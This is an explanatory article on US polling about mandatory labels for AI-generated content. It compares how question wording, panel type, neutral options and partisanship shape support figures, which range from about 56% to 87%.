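# Polling on public support for mandatory labeling of AI-generated content

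## What do polls about labeling AI-generated content ask?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video that many people cannot tell apart from human work. Since 2023, pollsters have asked the public whether such content should carry a sign of its origin. Nearly all report majority support, but in the United States that majority ranges from 56% to 87%, partly because pollsters ask different questions. For example, one asks whether people want to know that AI made a picture, while another asks whether the picture's maker should have to tell them.

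A *label* is a visible or audible notice that someone used AI to make or alter the content, such as the words "AI-generated" under a photo in a social media feed. A *watermark* is a signal that the generating software places in the content itself, often readable only by other software. For example, it may be a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels that viewers miss but a detection program can find. A *disclosure requirement* is a legal duty to tell the audience about the use of AI, in whatever form. For example, a law could require a political campaign to announce that AI produced the voice in its radio ad. Companies can label content without a legal requirement, and a law can require watermarks that people won't notice, so people who support one of these measures may not support another.

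### How pollsters arrive at a percentage

US pollsters now work mostly online and find respondents in two main ways. Some use a *probability panel*, a standing group that the pollster selected at random, usually from a list of postal addresses, so that nearly every adult had a chance of an invitation. Others use an *opt-in panel*, whose members volunteered, often after seeing an ad or a website that offers rewards for taking surveys. Pollsters then weight the answers from either kind of panel. If a sample has too many college graduates, for example, each person without a degree counts for a little more, as Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) explains.

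Probability-based panels are more accurate than opt-in panels, even after weighting. For Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, researchers gave the same questionnaire to nearly 30,000 adults from three panels of each kind in 2021 and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government data. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error came from "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and usually pick "yes", which matters for any poll where "yes" means supporting labels. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three screening methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents and found that none reliably solved the problem. Some bogus respondents are now AI-enabled bot farms, according to Dimock (2026)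 in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*. Pew has a stake in the comparison because it runs a probability panel, though the benchmarks it used are the government's. An extra three points of average error makes it harder to compare two polls but would not turn a 70% majority into a minority.

Polls also differ in whom they represent. Some sample all adults, while others sample only *registered voters*, leaving out people who cannot vote or have never registered. Results from registered voters therefore describe a group that is older, on average, than the adult population as a whole.

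The *margin of error* shows how far chance in selecting the sample could have moved a poll's result. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n) for a simple random sample of n people, or about 3 points either way for 1,000 people. The formula gives 1.4 points for 5,023 people, but Pew Research Center reports 1.6 for a survey of that size because weighting reduces the sample's precision to that of a simple random sample of about 3,750. The margin excludes other errors, such as those caused by misunderstood questions and people declining to take part. Pew puts the average total error at close to twice the stated margin.

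A pollster's *topline* is the most useful document for checking a news report about a poll, because it contains each question's exact wording and the overall results. A *crosstab* breaks the results down by group, such as party or age.

### Four questions that news reports merge

Some polls ask whether people *want to know* that AI made something, and a "yes" doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to tell them. Others ask whether those who use AI *should disclose it*, which does imply a duty, though perhaps only a moral one. For example, Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say it's highly important that their healthcare provider tells them* reports that in June 2026, 72% of US adults called it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them about using AI in their care. A patient could hold that view as a matter of good manners, without having a law in mind.

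Whether *companies should label* AI content is a separate question from whether the law should require them to, since a platform can adopt labels as its own policy. In a related survey of US social media users by the technology site CNET, 51% thought better AI labeling was needed online, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers doubt AI content, raising brand trust stakes*. That result doesn't show who they thought should do the labeling or whether it should be mandatory.

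Only a question about whether *the law should require* a label measures support for mandatory labeling. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled on a requirement in July 2023. Two years later, the survey company Verasight asked 1,509 adults whether they favored or opposed "requiring clear labels when content has been generated or heavily modified by AI". Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* reports that 71% were in favor. The question does not mention the government, so a respondent could have pictured a rule that YouTube or Instagram imposes on its users. In May 2026, Verasight asked whether a political campaign that uses AI for its messages should "be required to disclose" this, again without saying who would require it. *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* reports that 74% answered "yes, always". Still, asking whether something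 should be required comes much closer to measuring support for a law than asking whether people "want to know".

A high figure on one of these questions does not guarantee a high figure on another, because people can hold these views in any combination. Someone may badly want to know which pictures are AI-made but oppose a labeling law because they dislike regulation or believe software will identify such pictures. Someone else may be confident they can spot fakes but support a law to protect relatives who are more easily fooled.

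### What Pew's 76% measures

The most widely available figure on the wish to know comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization in Washington. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 US adults from Pew's probability panel on June 9–15, 2025. Respondents saw two items about "pictures, video and text" on the same screen, in random order. One was about how important it was for them to "be able to tell if these things were made by" AI or by people. The other was about how confident they were that they could. The topline from Pew Research Center (2025) has the full distribution, in percent of all adults:

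| Answer | Important to be able to tell | Confident of being able to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely | 46 | 3 |
| Very | 30 | 9 |
| Somewhat | 17 | 35 |
| Not too | 4 | 35 |
| Not at all | 2 | 18 |

Adding the top two rows gives the figures that Pew publicized: 76% consider it extremely or very important to be able to tell, and 12% are extremely or very confident that they can. More than half (53%) are not too or not at all confident. Respondents rated their own ability and Pew did not test them with pictures, so the 12% could overstate or understate how many people can actually tell.

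Neither item mentions a label, a company or a law. The 76% measures how much people want to be able to detect AI-generated content. A label could give them that ability, but so could a detection tool on their phone or a lesson in spotting fakes. Kennedy and colleagues put the result under the heading of detecting content and related it to a broader wish for control, noting that 61% of the same respondents wanted more say over how AI is used in their lives.

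Search Engine Journal, a publication for online marketers, changed the figure's meaning in its headline, *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection*, and in its summary, which said 76% of adults wanted AI content labeled. The body of the story correctly described the item as asking about the importance of knowing whether content is AI-generated. The story did not report support for a law, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily infer it. In its advice to journalists, Pew Research Center (2024) had warned against paraphrases that mislead readers about the question behind a result.

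If three quarters of adults want to be able to tell what AI made and few trust their own ability to do so, most of them would probably welcome a label. Their answers are much weaker evidence that they would support a law requiring one. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that in February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Some of those people may want to know what AI made but expect nothing useful from a federal rule.

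In the same survey, however, 59% had equally low confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, which gives little support for leaving labeling to the industry. People with low confidence in government may also still want a law, because people often support rules that they expect officials to enforce badly. Some of this low confidence seems to depend on which party is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans (both groups include people who lean toward the party). Pollsters have to ask about a labeling law directly to find out what people think of it, because answers about trust cannot settle that.

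### Has Pew asked about mandatory labels?

Pew's published AI results from its surveys of June 2025, February 2026 and June 2026 include no question on mandatory labels. In the February topline, based on 5,119 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) reports on chatbots, smart devices, the pace of AI and confidence in regulation, and says it is holding some questions for later release. Pew has released results from the June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults in parts. In a topline issued in August, Pew Research Center (2026) reports just two questions, one on excitement and concern about AI and one on jobs, and again says it is holding others. In October, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) used the same survey to report on AI in medicine in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. The unpublished questions could still include one on labeling. For now, the healthcare question is the closest to a disclosure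 item in Pew's 2026 results, and it is about what patients find important in one setting.

In an older survey, from February 2024, Pew Research Center asked 10,133 adults whether AI programs that generate text and images need to credit the sources they rely on. 54% said yes, 14% said no, and about a third were not sure. The share in favor of credit rose to 75% for a program that repeats a journalist's text nearly word for word. Unlike the 76% item, this question is about an obligation, but the obligation is to credit sources rather than to disclose that a machine produced the output. The results therefore don't measure support for labels. For example, an AI-made image in the style of a living painter could be labeled "AI-generated" without naming the painter.

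### Why people want to know

Pew's June 2025 survey also asked how people would react if they learned, after the fact, that AI had been used in seven imagined situations. Each situation went to about half the sample. The strongest reaction was to a local candidate's speech that respondents imagined liking before they found out the candidate had used AI to write it. Of those asked, 71% would feel less favorable toward the candidate, 3% would feel more favorable, and 25% would not change their view, according to the topline from Pew Research Center. When asked about an informative article on a news site they often visit, 56% would feel less confident about what they had learned if they found out AI wrote it, and 36% would not change their view.

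Art drew milder responses. In Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, 49% said they would like a painting less if they learned that AI made it, and 38% said the same of a song. A majority said this would not change their opinion of the song. Among adults under 30, 66% would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those 65 and older.

For many people, then, knowing whether AI made something affects whether they trust a source or back a candidate, which gives them a practical reason to want AI use disclosed. Fear of deception probably plays a part as well. Pew asked some respondents who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words, and 11% named the difficulty of telling what is real, including *deepfakes* (realistic AI-made images, audio or video that falsely show a real person or event).

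In nearly all of the seven scenarios, people find out that AI was used only after they have enjoyed the speech or learned from the article, so some of their displeasure may be at not having been told sooner. Pew's items cannot separate that reaction from objections to the AI itself. A candidate who disclosed the use of AI at the start might lose less support than the 71% suggests, or might lose just as much. If voters do object to the AI itself, campaigns have a good reason not to disclose it, and voluntary labels would tend to be missing from the speeches where voters most want them. That is an argument for requiring labels by law, but Pew did not ask respondents whether they agreed with it.

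## How large are the majorities, and do Republicans and Democrats differ?

In the main US polls since 2023, between 62% and 84% of respondents support labeling or disclosure, and no pollster reports more than 20% against. The lowest figures come from YouGov (2024), which asked 3,338 adults about election content.

Advocacy groups commissioned or helped conduct two of the polls. The AI Policy Institute hired YouGov for its first survey. Accountable Tech, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, polled with the progressive research group Data for Progress. Fairclough and Blank present the results of that poll in *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

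Universities ran four more polls. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation published two questionnaires with full results, *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) covers a poll by the polling company Ipsos. Washington State University's *WSU 2024 Report on Ethical Marketing* (2025) covers advertising and brands.

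The rest come from businesses. HarrisX polled for the entertainment magazine Variety, which published the results in *U.S. Consumers Strongly Support Government Regulation on AI Content*. Verasight sponsored its own 2025 survey. Meltwater, which sells media and consumer research to companies, worked with YouGov on a survey of seven countries.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What to label or disclose | % for | % against |
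|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, by YouGov | July 18–21, 2023 | 1,001 voters | AI-generated images | 76 | – |
| Data for Progress and Accountable Tech | Jan. 31–Feb. 5, 2024 | About 1,230 likely voters | AI content used to influence an election | 83 | – |
| Program for Public Consultation | Feb. 16–23, 2024 | About 2,400 registered voters | Deepfakes shared publicly | 83 | 16 |
| HarrisX for Variety | March 2024 | US consumers | Video made entirely with AI | 74 | – |
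| YouGov | Sept. 19, 2024 | 3,338 adults | Deceptive AI content in political ads | 62 | 17 |
| YouGov | Sept. 19, 2024 | 3,338 adults | Deceptive election content (websites must label or remove it) | 65 | 12 |
| Washington State University | Oct. 7–18, 2024 | 1,000 adults | AI use in marketing | 76 | – |
| Verasight | July 30–Aug. 4, 2025 | 1,509 adults | Content that AI generated or heavily modified | 71 | 6 |
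| Program for Public Consultation | July 30–Aug. 7, 2025 | 1,202 adults | Deepfakes shared publicly | 80 | 20 |
| Boston University, by Ipsos | Aug. 22–25, 2025 | US adults | AI content on social media | 84 | 4 |
| Meltwater and YouGov | Published April 2026 | Consumers in seven countries | AI-generated content | 86 | – |
| Verasight | May 13–18, 2026 | 1,000 adults | AI use in campaign messages | 74 | 4 |

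A dash marks a missing figure. In the last row, the 74% want disclosure "always".

Equal percentages in the table can reflect different opinions. The AI Policy Institute's 76% is about a requirement for images, while Washington State University's 76% is about disclosure in marketing.

### Polls by advocacy groups

The AI Policy Institute opens the announcement of its July 2023 result by saying that 76% of voters want AI-generated images "marked with proof" that a computer made them. In its list of findings, it says the same 76% want images "to be required to contain proof". Only the second wording describes a mandate, and under either wording the proof could be a visible label or a watermark. The institute claims bipartisan support for AI policies in general, but its announcement gives no party breakdown for this question.

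The institute says the field lacks an organization to "gauge and shape public opinion", and that it will use polling to press lawmakers to act. An advocate can influence a poll by choosing and wording the questions, even when an outside company collects the answers. But 76% is no higher than several universities found with their own questions, so there is little sign that the institute inflated the figure.

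By February 2024 the AI Policy Institute was promoting results on measures tougher than labeling. Its *American Voters Support Liability For Companies That Produce Political Deepfakes* reports a poll of 1,103 voters on legal liability and bans, but gives no result on labels. While 84% said companies should be held liable when people use their AI models to make fake political content, only 70% supported legislation to that effect. Opposition was 4% on the first question and 13% on the second. If there is a similar gap for labels, polls that ask whether AI content "should" be labeled will overstate support for a law requiring it.

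Data for Progress found 83% support for requiring AI companies to label content that people use to influence an election. Before answering, respondents read a short description of deepfakes and said how concerned they were about them in the coming election, which may have raised support by reminding them of the harm. Fairclough and Blank report that in a separate survey of likely voters, at least 80% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported a disclosure rule for people who make deepfakes. Anyone who used AI to show a person saying or doing something that never happened would have to disclose that it was fake, for example with a watermark on the video.

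### Labels for different kinds of content

HarrisX asked about several media in one survey, which makes the answers easier to compare than those from separate polls. Of its respondents, 74% wanted the government to require labels on video made entirely with AI, and more than 60% wanted the same for music, captions and sounds. People may worry most about video because a fake video, unlike a song, can pass as evidence that something happened. *U.S. Consumers Strongly Support Government Regulation on AI Content* reports that when respondents ranked possible regulations, they put rules that hold developers responsible for what their AI produces first. Only 24% agreed that regulation would hurt innovation and job creation.

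Boston University's 84% is the highest US figure in the table, but the survey's wording was unusual. Respondents said how far they agreed that AI-generated content on social media "should be clearly labeled and watermarked". The statement combines two measures, and someone who wanted a visible label but had no view on watermarks would probably have agreed anyway. It also doesn't say that anyone should be required to label or watermark content. In the same survey, 81% agreed that platforms "should be *required*" to remove unauthorized deepfakes.

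In both the Boston University and Verasight polls, about half of US adults seem to strongly support mandatory labels. In the Boston University survey, 51% strongly agreed, 32% agreed, and 12% took neither side. In Verasight's, 50% strongly favored requiring labels, 21% somewhat favored it, 15% were neutral, and 8% were unsure. The difference in total support, 84% versus 71%, therefore comes almost entirely from people with milder opinions, whose answers probably depend more on the question's wording.

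### What happens when people hear both sides

Most polls record what people already think about labels. The University of Maryland's program runs what it calls a public consultation survey, in which respondents read a briefing on a proposal, judge arguments for and against it, and then say whether they favor it. Experts from each side of the debate review the material beforehand.

The labeling proposal is also more specific than those in the other polls here. It would require every publicly distributed deepfake image or video, such as one posted online or shown on television, to carry a label saying that it is not real and was generated by AI. On a video, the label would have to stay on screen as long as the deepfake does, and an audio deepfake would have to open with a spoken statement. The proposal exempts entertainment, such as a film that makes an actor look younger, if the person shown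 has consented.

Respondents then rated four arguments, with these results in the two years:

| Argument | Convincing in 2024 (%) | Convincing in 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| For: deepfakes can ruin a person's reputation, job and relationships | 90 | 84 |
| For: unlabeled deepfakes harm democracy and markets, and let politicians dismiss real footage as fake | 89 | 83 |
| Against: defamation law already covers harmful deepfakes | 40 | 53 |
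| Against: labels restrict free speech, and people will trust any fake that lacks one | 53 | 57 |

Many people found both sides convincing but still favored the law. In 2025, majorities accepted each argument against it, yet 80% favored it in the end and 20% opposed it. It helps explain this result that 56% found the argument for the law about reputations *very* convincing, compared with 21% for the opposing argument about defamation law and 23% for the one about free speech.

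The second opposing argument contains the most serious practical objection to mandatory labels. People who want to deceive can remove a label or never add one, and once most fakes carry labels, viewers may assume an unlabeled fake is real. The questionnaire combines this objection with points about free speech, the cost of a new bureaucracy and a comparison with Photoshop, so the 57% figure doesn't measure how many people found it convincing on its own. A large majority still favored the law after reading the argument.

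Before the final question, respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". In 2025, 74% gave it 6 or more, 14% gave it 5, and 12% gave it less. The final question offered only "favor" and "oppose", and 80% chose "favor". Comparing the two results suggests that about 6 of those 80 points came from people who found the law tolerable at best.

### Did support fall between 2024 and 2025?

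Support in the Maryland polls fell from 83% to 80%, with the wording of the proposal unchanged. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that support for its two deepfake policies "has not moved more than a few percent".

Chance alone can almost account for the difference. In 2024 the program put the labeling question to two randomly chosen thirds of its 3,610 respondents, or about 2,400 people. For two simple random samples of the sizes in 2024 and 2025, the margin of error on the change is

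1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 2,400 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,202) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points. A drop of 3 points is just outside that margin, and weighting widens the margin somewhat, so the result is borderline even before considering who took part.

The bigger problem is that the two surveys sampled different populations. The Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sampled registered voters from a single company's online panel, while the program's 2025 survey sampled all adults, using several opt-in panels. The share of respondents who had heard only a little or nothing about recent developments in AI rose from 25% to 31%, and among independents from 26% to 46%. Americans are unlikely to have known less about AI in August 2025 than in February 2024, so the second survey probably reached more people who don't follow the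 news.

That also makes the changes in the argument ratings hard to interpret. The share convinced by the defamation argument grew by 13 points, far more than chance would produce. People may have become more skeptical of new laws, or less attentive respondents may find more arguments plausible. A third survey of registered voters would help determine the cause.

### Republicans, Democrats and independents

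Republicans and Democrats barely differ on labels. Three US polls have published party figures for a labeling requirement:

| Poll | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Independents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress and Accountable Tech, early 2024 | 81 | 85 | 84 |
| Program for Public Consultation, Feb. 2024 | 83 | 85 | 76 |
| Program for Public Consultation, July–Aug. 2025 | 83 | 81 | 65 |

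The gap between the parties never exceeds 4 points, and in 2025 Republicans were slightly more supportive. Boston University's party figures for two related statements show a somewhat larger gap. For example, 80% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats agreed that platforms should have to remove unauthorized deepfakes.

Labels have also divided the parties less than other AI rules have. In the 2024 Maryland survey, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to favor government tests for AI programs that make important decisions and 14 points more likely to favor making companies disclose their training data to the government, but only 2 points more likely to favor deepfake labels. By 2025, Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats of both testing and disclosure. The change of president may have made Republicans more comfortable with federal power over AI, but the sample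 also changed, which limits what anyone can infer from the comparison.

Results for independents vary between polls. Their support in 2025 was 65%, 16 points below Democrats'. The way the party results combine into the national ones suggests that independents made up only about a sixth of the sample, or some 200 people. That implies a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. In the Data for Progress poll, however, independents were as supportive as Democrats.

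This probably reflects low interest more than hostility. In 2025, independents found the arguments for labels less convincing than members of either party did, but they found the arguments against labels no more convincing than Democrats did. Independents had also heard the least about AI. Data for Progress polled only likely voters, so its independents were presumably more engaged with politics than independents in a sample of all adults.

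### Red states, blue states and age

In the 2025 Maryland survey, Republicans support labels slightly more than Democrats do, yet support is lower in very red states (74%) than in very blue ones (85%). Both can be true because the state groups are based on where respondents live, whatever their own party. Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) uses the Cook Partisan Voting Index, which measures how strongly a state leans toward one party, to define "very red" as the quarter of respondents living in the most Republican states and "very blue" as the quarter in the most Democratic states.

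With about 300 people in each group, an 11-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce. Republican opposition to labels can't explain it, so it must reflect something else about the people who live in those states. Income and education are plausible explanations. Support was 70% among people with household incomes under $30,000 and 85% among those above $150,000. It was 76% among people with a high school education or less and 89% among those with postgraduate degrees. People in very red states have lower incomes on average, but the published crosstabs don't show state and income together, so this is a guess. In 2024 the gap between the reddest and bluest states was only 5 points.

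Age matters less. In 2025, support was 79% among adults under 45, 80% among those aged 45 to 54, 75% among those aged 55 to 64, and 84% among those 65 and older. Support doesn't rise or fall steadily with age, and each figure is based on a fraction of the 1,202 respondents. Younger adults were much more likely than older ones to tell Pew that they would like a painting less if AI had made it, but support for a deepfake labeling law doesn't show the same age gap. Younger adults may support the law because AI art bothers them more, and older adults because they worry more about being fooled.

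### Polls from 2026

The clearest US result from 2026 is Verasight's May question on campaign messages. In that poll, 74% would always require campaigns to disclose AI use, 10% would require it only for images, video or audio, and 8% only for misleading or deceptive content. In total, 92% supported some requirement. Verasight offered three versions of "yes" and one "no", which may have steered some undecided people toward a "yes". Still, 74% chose the strictest version over milder ones, which is stronger evidence of support than agreement with a single broad statement.

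In the same survey, 45% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for materials such as websites, ads and canvassing scripts. Pew found a stronger negative reaction to an AI-written speech.

Daily Tribune's *Transparency always wins* (2026) reports the year's highest figure, from an international survey by Meltwater and YouGov in which 86% of consumers wanted disclosure of AI-generated content. This doesn't measure support for a law, and it pools seven countries, so it isn't a US estimate. American and British respondents were the most skeptical about AI's benefits, according to Daily Guardian's *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*, so the US figure could well differ from the average. Meltwater, which has 27,000 customers, also has a commercial interest in the subject. One of its executives presented the results as an opportunity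 for brands that "lead with clarity and accountability" to win trust.

A lower figure appeared in October in Talker News' *Why nearly 3 in 5 agree brands must disclose AI use* (2026), which reports on a survey by Talker Research. "Nearly 3 in 5" is well below Washington State University's 76% on AI in marketing, but these were different surveys with different questions, so the gap doesn't mean that support fell in two years. "Must" in the headline could refer to either a legal duty or good business practice. In the same survey, 66% said they were comfortable using AI in their personal and professional lives.

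Talker Research also polled for the broadcaster Scripps News shortly before the midterm elections. *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports how many voters believe AI ads fooled them. That belief might lead someone to want labels, but the figure doesn't measure support for them. It also leaves out people who were fooled and never found out.

### Is support rising or falling?

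No pollster has repeated a labeling question often enough to show a trend. The Maryland question comes closest, but it was asked only twice, each time of a different population. Verasight's results of 71% in 2025 and 74% in 2026 come from different questions, one about content in general and the other about political campaigns. The AI Policy Institute, Data for Progress, HarrisX and Boston University each provide only one result.

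People's experience of AI content has changed faster than these polls can track. Bernard (2024) reports in *Poll Indicates Broad Support for Regulating AI-Generated Media Related to Elections* that the share of registered voters who said they had seen political content on social media that they believed was AI-made rose from 47% to 58% between June and August 2024. Greater exposure could increase demand for labels, or it could persuade people that labels won't work. Support is unlikely to have collapsed, since polls found majorities in every year from 2023 to 2026, but they could have missed a change of 5 or even 10 points.

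## How much do wording and sampling change the result?

In late August 2024, 87% of respondents in a YouGov poll supported a disclosure requirement for AI in political ads. About three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question and only 62% were in favor. Tech Policy Press, a website about technology policy, ran the first poll with YouGov, and Bernard reported the results. YouGov (2024) published the second. Both polls also included a question about banning deceptive content:

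| | August 26–28, 2024 | September 19, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,118 registered voters | 3,338 adults |
| Label question | "Requiring a disclosure for the use of generative AI in political advertisements" | Requiring labels on "deceptive AI-generated audio, video, and images" in political ads |
| For / against / neither (%) | 87 / 5 / 8 | 62 / 17 / 20 |
| Ban question | Prohibiting deceptive AI posts about federal candidates that aim to sway an election or raise money | Banning people from knowingly sharing deceptive AI content about an election in the months around it |
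| For / against / neither (%) | 78 / 10 / 12 | 57 / 20 / 23 |

Bernard summarizes the August questions instead of quoting them and gives only the shares for and against, so "neither" in the August column is the remainder. In September, "neither" means "not sure".

### Why did two YouGov polls differ by 25 points?

Chance can't explain the gap. For two simple random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference is

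1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,118 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 3,338) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 points. Weighting makes the margin larger. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), the topline of another YouGov poll, gives the correction: multiply by √(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. If the weights in both polls varied as much as in a YouGov survey from March 2024, where CV was 0.847, the margin would be 3.4 points.

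The difference between voters and adults explains a little more of the gap, since older respondents were more supportive in August and registered voters are older on average than adults as a whole. But it is unlikely to explain all of it. If 70% of adults are registered and 87% of those support labels, registered voters alone would bring total support to 61%. For the total to be 62%, only about 4% of unregistered adults could be in favor.

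The March 2024 survey allows a more realistic estimate. YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) reports the views of 1,043 adult citizens on a list of technology rules, with separate results for people who voted for Biden or Trump in 2020. On nine of the rules, support among these voters combined was at most 3 points higher than among all respondents. For example, about 64% of these voters and 61% of all respondents wanted Congress to regulate microtargeting, the practice of aiming political ads at narrow groups. Past voters aren't quite the same as registered voters, but an effect of around 3 points would leave more than 20 points of the difference unexplained.

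An increase in unsure respondents accounts for about half of the gap between the two polls. The share taking neither side rose by 12 points, and opposition also rose by 12. Even if all of the additional unsure respondents had supported labels, support in September would have been only 74%.

The word "deceptive" could explain some of the added opposition. People who want labels on every AI ad might oppose a rule that requires them only on deceptive ones, and so might people who want deceptive ads banned. Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University asked people about three approaches that states have taken: labels on all political ads that use AI, labels only on deceptive ones, and a ban on deceptive ones. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen says respondents were least supportive of labeling only deceptive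 uses. He gives no percentages, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The ban questions suggest that wording has a modest effect. Both used the word "deceptive", yet support for a ban fell from 78% to 57%. That 21-point drop is nearly as large as the drop for labels, so most of the drop for labels probably comes from something that affected both the label and ban questions. The comparison is imperfect because the two bans covered different things.

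Some of the 17% who opposed labels in September may have preferred a ban. YouGov (2024) found majority support for a ban in the same survey, but the totals don't show how many people supported the ban and opposed the labels. In a third question, YouGov asked about requiring popular websites to remove or label deceptive election content, and 65% were in favor and 12% against. Opposition was 5 points lower than for labels alone, as one would expect if a few opponents of labels wanted removal. However, this question also placed the duty on websites instead of advertisers and gave them three days to act after a complaint, and either change could have lowered opposition too.

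The most plausible remaining cause is a difference in how much explanation respondents received. In September 2024, YouGov asked 1,136 registered voters about a California bill on AI safety testing, after a description that mentioned biological weapons and attacks on the power grid. Only 10% were unsure, according to Economic Security Project Action's topline. In the March survey, which named each rule in a short phrase, 25% were unsure about microtargeting. The topics are too different for the comparison to prove anything, but people who have just read what a rule would do and why have less reason to answer "not sure". If the August questions described the bills behind them in more detail than the September questions did, that could explain much of the gap.

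### The lowest figures

The lowest US figures on labels come from an October 2023 poll by AP-NORC (2023), a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC asked 1,017 adults whether they would "favor, oppose, or neither favor nor oppose" several measures. Support was 65% for technology companies labeling all AI content made on their platforms, 58% for social media platforms labeling all AI content that users share, and 56% for news outlets labeling all use of AI in articles and videos.

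Because the same people answered all three questions on the same scale, the 9-point range must come from the questions themselves. People may see labeling as mainly the job of the companies that make the tools. They may also think labeling *all* use of AI in journalism goes too far, since it could cover a reporter who used AI only to fix grammar.

None of the three items mentions a law or a requirement, so people who dislike regulation but favor voluntary labels could also express support. Support was still lower than in most polls that asked about requirements, so other features of the survey probably reduced it.

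In the same poll, 54% supported a federal ban on all AI content in political ads, while 66% supported a ban limited to AI content with false or misleading images in such ads. In Brennen's study, however, limiting a label to deceptive uses made it less popular than labels on all uses. Both results make sense if people want labels on most AI content and bans only on the worst of it.

AP-NORC's figures may also be lower because its sample came from a probability panel, which has fewer bogus respondents than an opt-in panel like YouGov's. AP-NORC also removed 51 interviews from people who rushed, skipped half the questions or gave the same answer to every item in a list. But Pew found a 3-point difference in average error between the two kinds of panel, which is too small to explain most of a 20- or 30-point gap. Probability panels have problems too, since only about 3% of the people NORC originally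 selected for such a survey take part, and they may be unusually interested in public affairs.

### What if everyone had taken a side?

A *neutral option*, such as "neither favor nor oppose", lowers support by giving people who might have said "favor" another answer to choose. One way to remove its effect is to count only those who took a side:

support ÷ (support + opposition).

AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2024), the codebook for the October 2023 poll, gives results to two decimals. For labels by technology companies, 64.93% were in favor and 12.43% against, so the result is 64.93 ÷ 77.36, or 84%. The same calculation for six poll questions gives:

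| Question | For (%) | Against (%) | Neutral, unsure or no answer (%) | For, among those taking a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, technology companies | 65 | 12 | 23 | 84 |
| AP-NORC, social media platforms | 58 | 18 | 25 | 76 |
| AP-NORC, news outlets | 56 | 20 | 24 | 74 |
| YouGov, September 2024 | 62 | 17 | 20 | 78 |
| Tech Policy Press and YouGov, August 2024 | 87 | 5 | 8 | 95 |
| Verasight, 2025 | 71 | 6 | 23 | 92 |

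The spread shrinks from 31 points to 21, so neutral and unsure answers explain about a third of it. The rest reflects real differences in opposition. For example, Verasight and AP-NORC had almost the same share of neutral and unsure answers, but 6% opposed labels in Verasight's poll and 20% opposed labels by news outlets in AP-NORC's. Offering a neutral option doesn't always reduce support much. Boston University offered one and found 84% in favor.

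The calculation assumes that people in the middle would split the same way as everyone else if they had to choose, but two polls suggest that they lean more toward "no" than everyone else. The poll on the California bill first offered a "not sure" answer, and 78% supported the bill while 12% opposed it. Leaving out the unsure raises support to 87%. YouGov then gave the same voters a *forced choice* between the governor signing or rejecting the bill, and 80% said "sign". The net result is as if 2 of the 10 unsure percentage points had moved to support and 8 to opposition.

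The University of Maryland's 2025 survey allows a similar check for labels. Leaving out the people who gave the labeling law the middle rating puts support at 86%, compared with 80% in the forced choice that followed. In both surveys this calculation overstated support by 6 or 7 points, and it could overstate it by more in polls where nearly a quarter of respondents are in the middle. If the 20% who were unsure in YouGov's September poll had split like the voters on the California bill, support would have been 66%, still a clear majority, rather than 78%.

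### Free speech and deception

Polls about free speech can seem to conflict with polls showing majority support for labels. In May 2025, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,005 registered voters for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a group that defends free speech. According to FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025), 47% prioritized protecting free speech in politics, while 37% prioritized stopping deceptive content. But 60% thought that sharing AI-generated content did more harm to elections than government regulation of that content.

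FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics* gives more of the wording. Respondents could choose free speech "even if that means allowing some deceptive content", or choose to stop deception even if that limited speech the First Amendment would otherwise protect. Someone could reasonably worry more about AI content than about regulation and still think that fighting deception doesn't justify limiting protected speech.

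A label leaves the content online or on air and tells the audience how it was made, so it doesn't force most people to make that choice. A voter who would let a misleading ad run can still want it labeled, and could therefore belong to both FIRE's 47% and the majority for labels.

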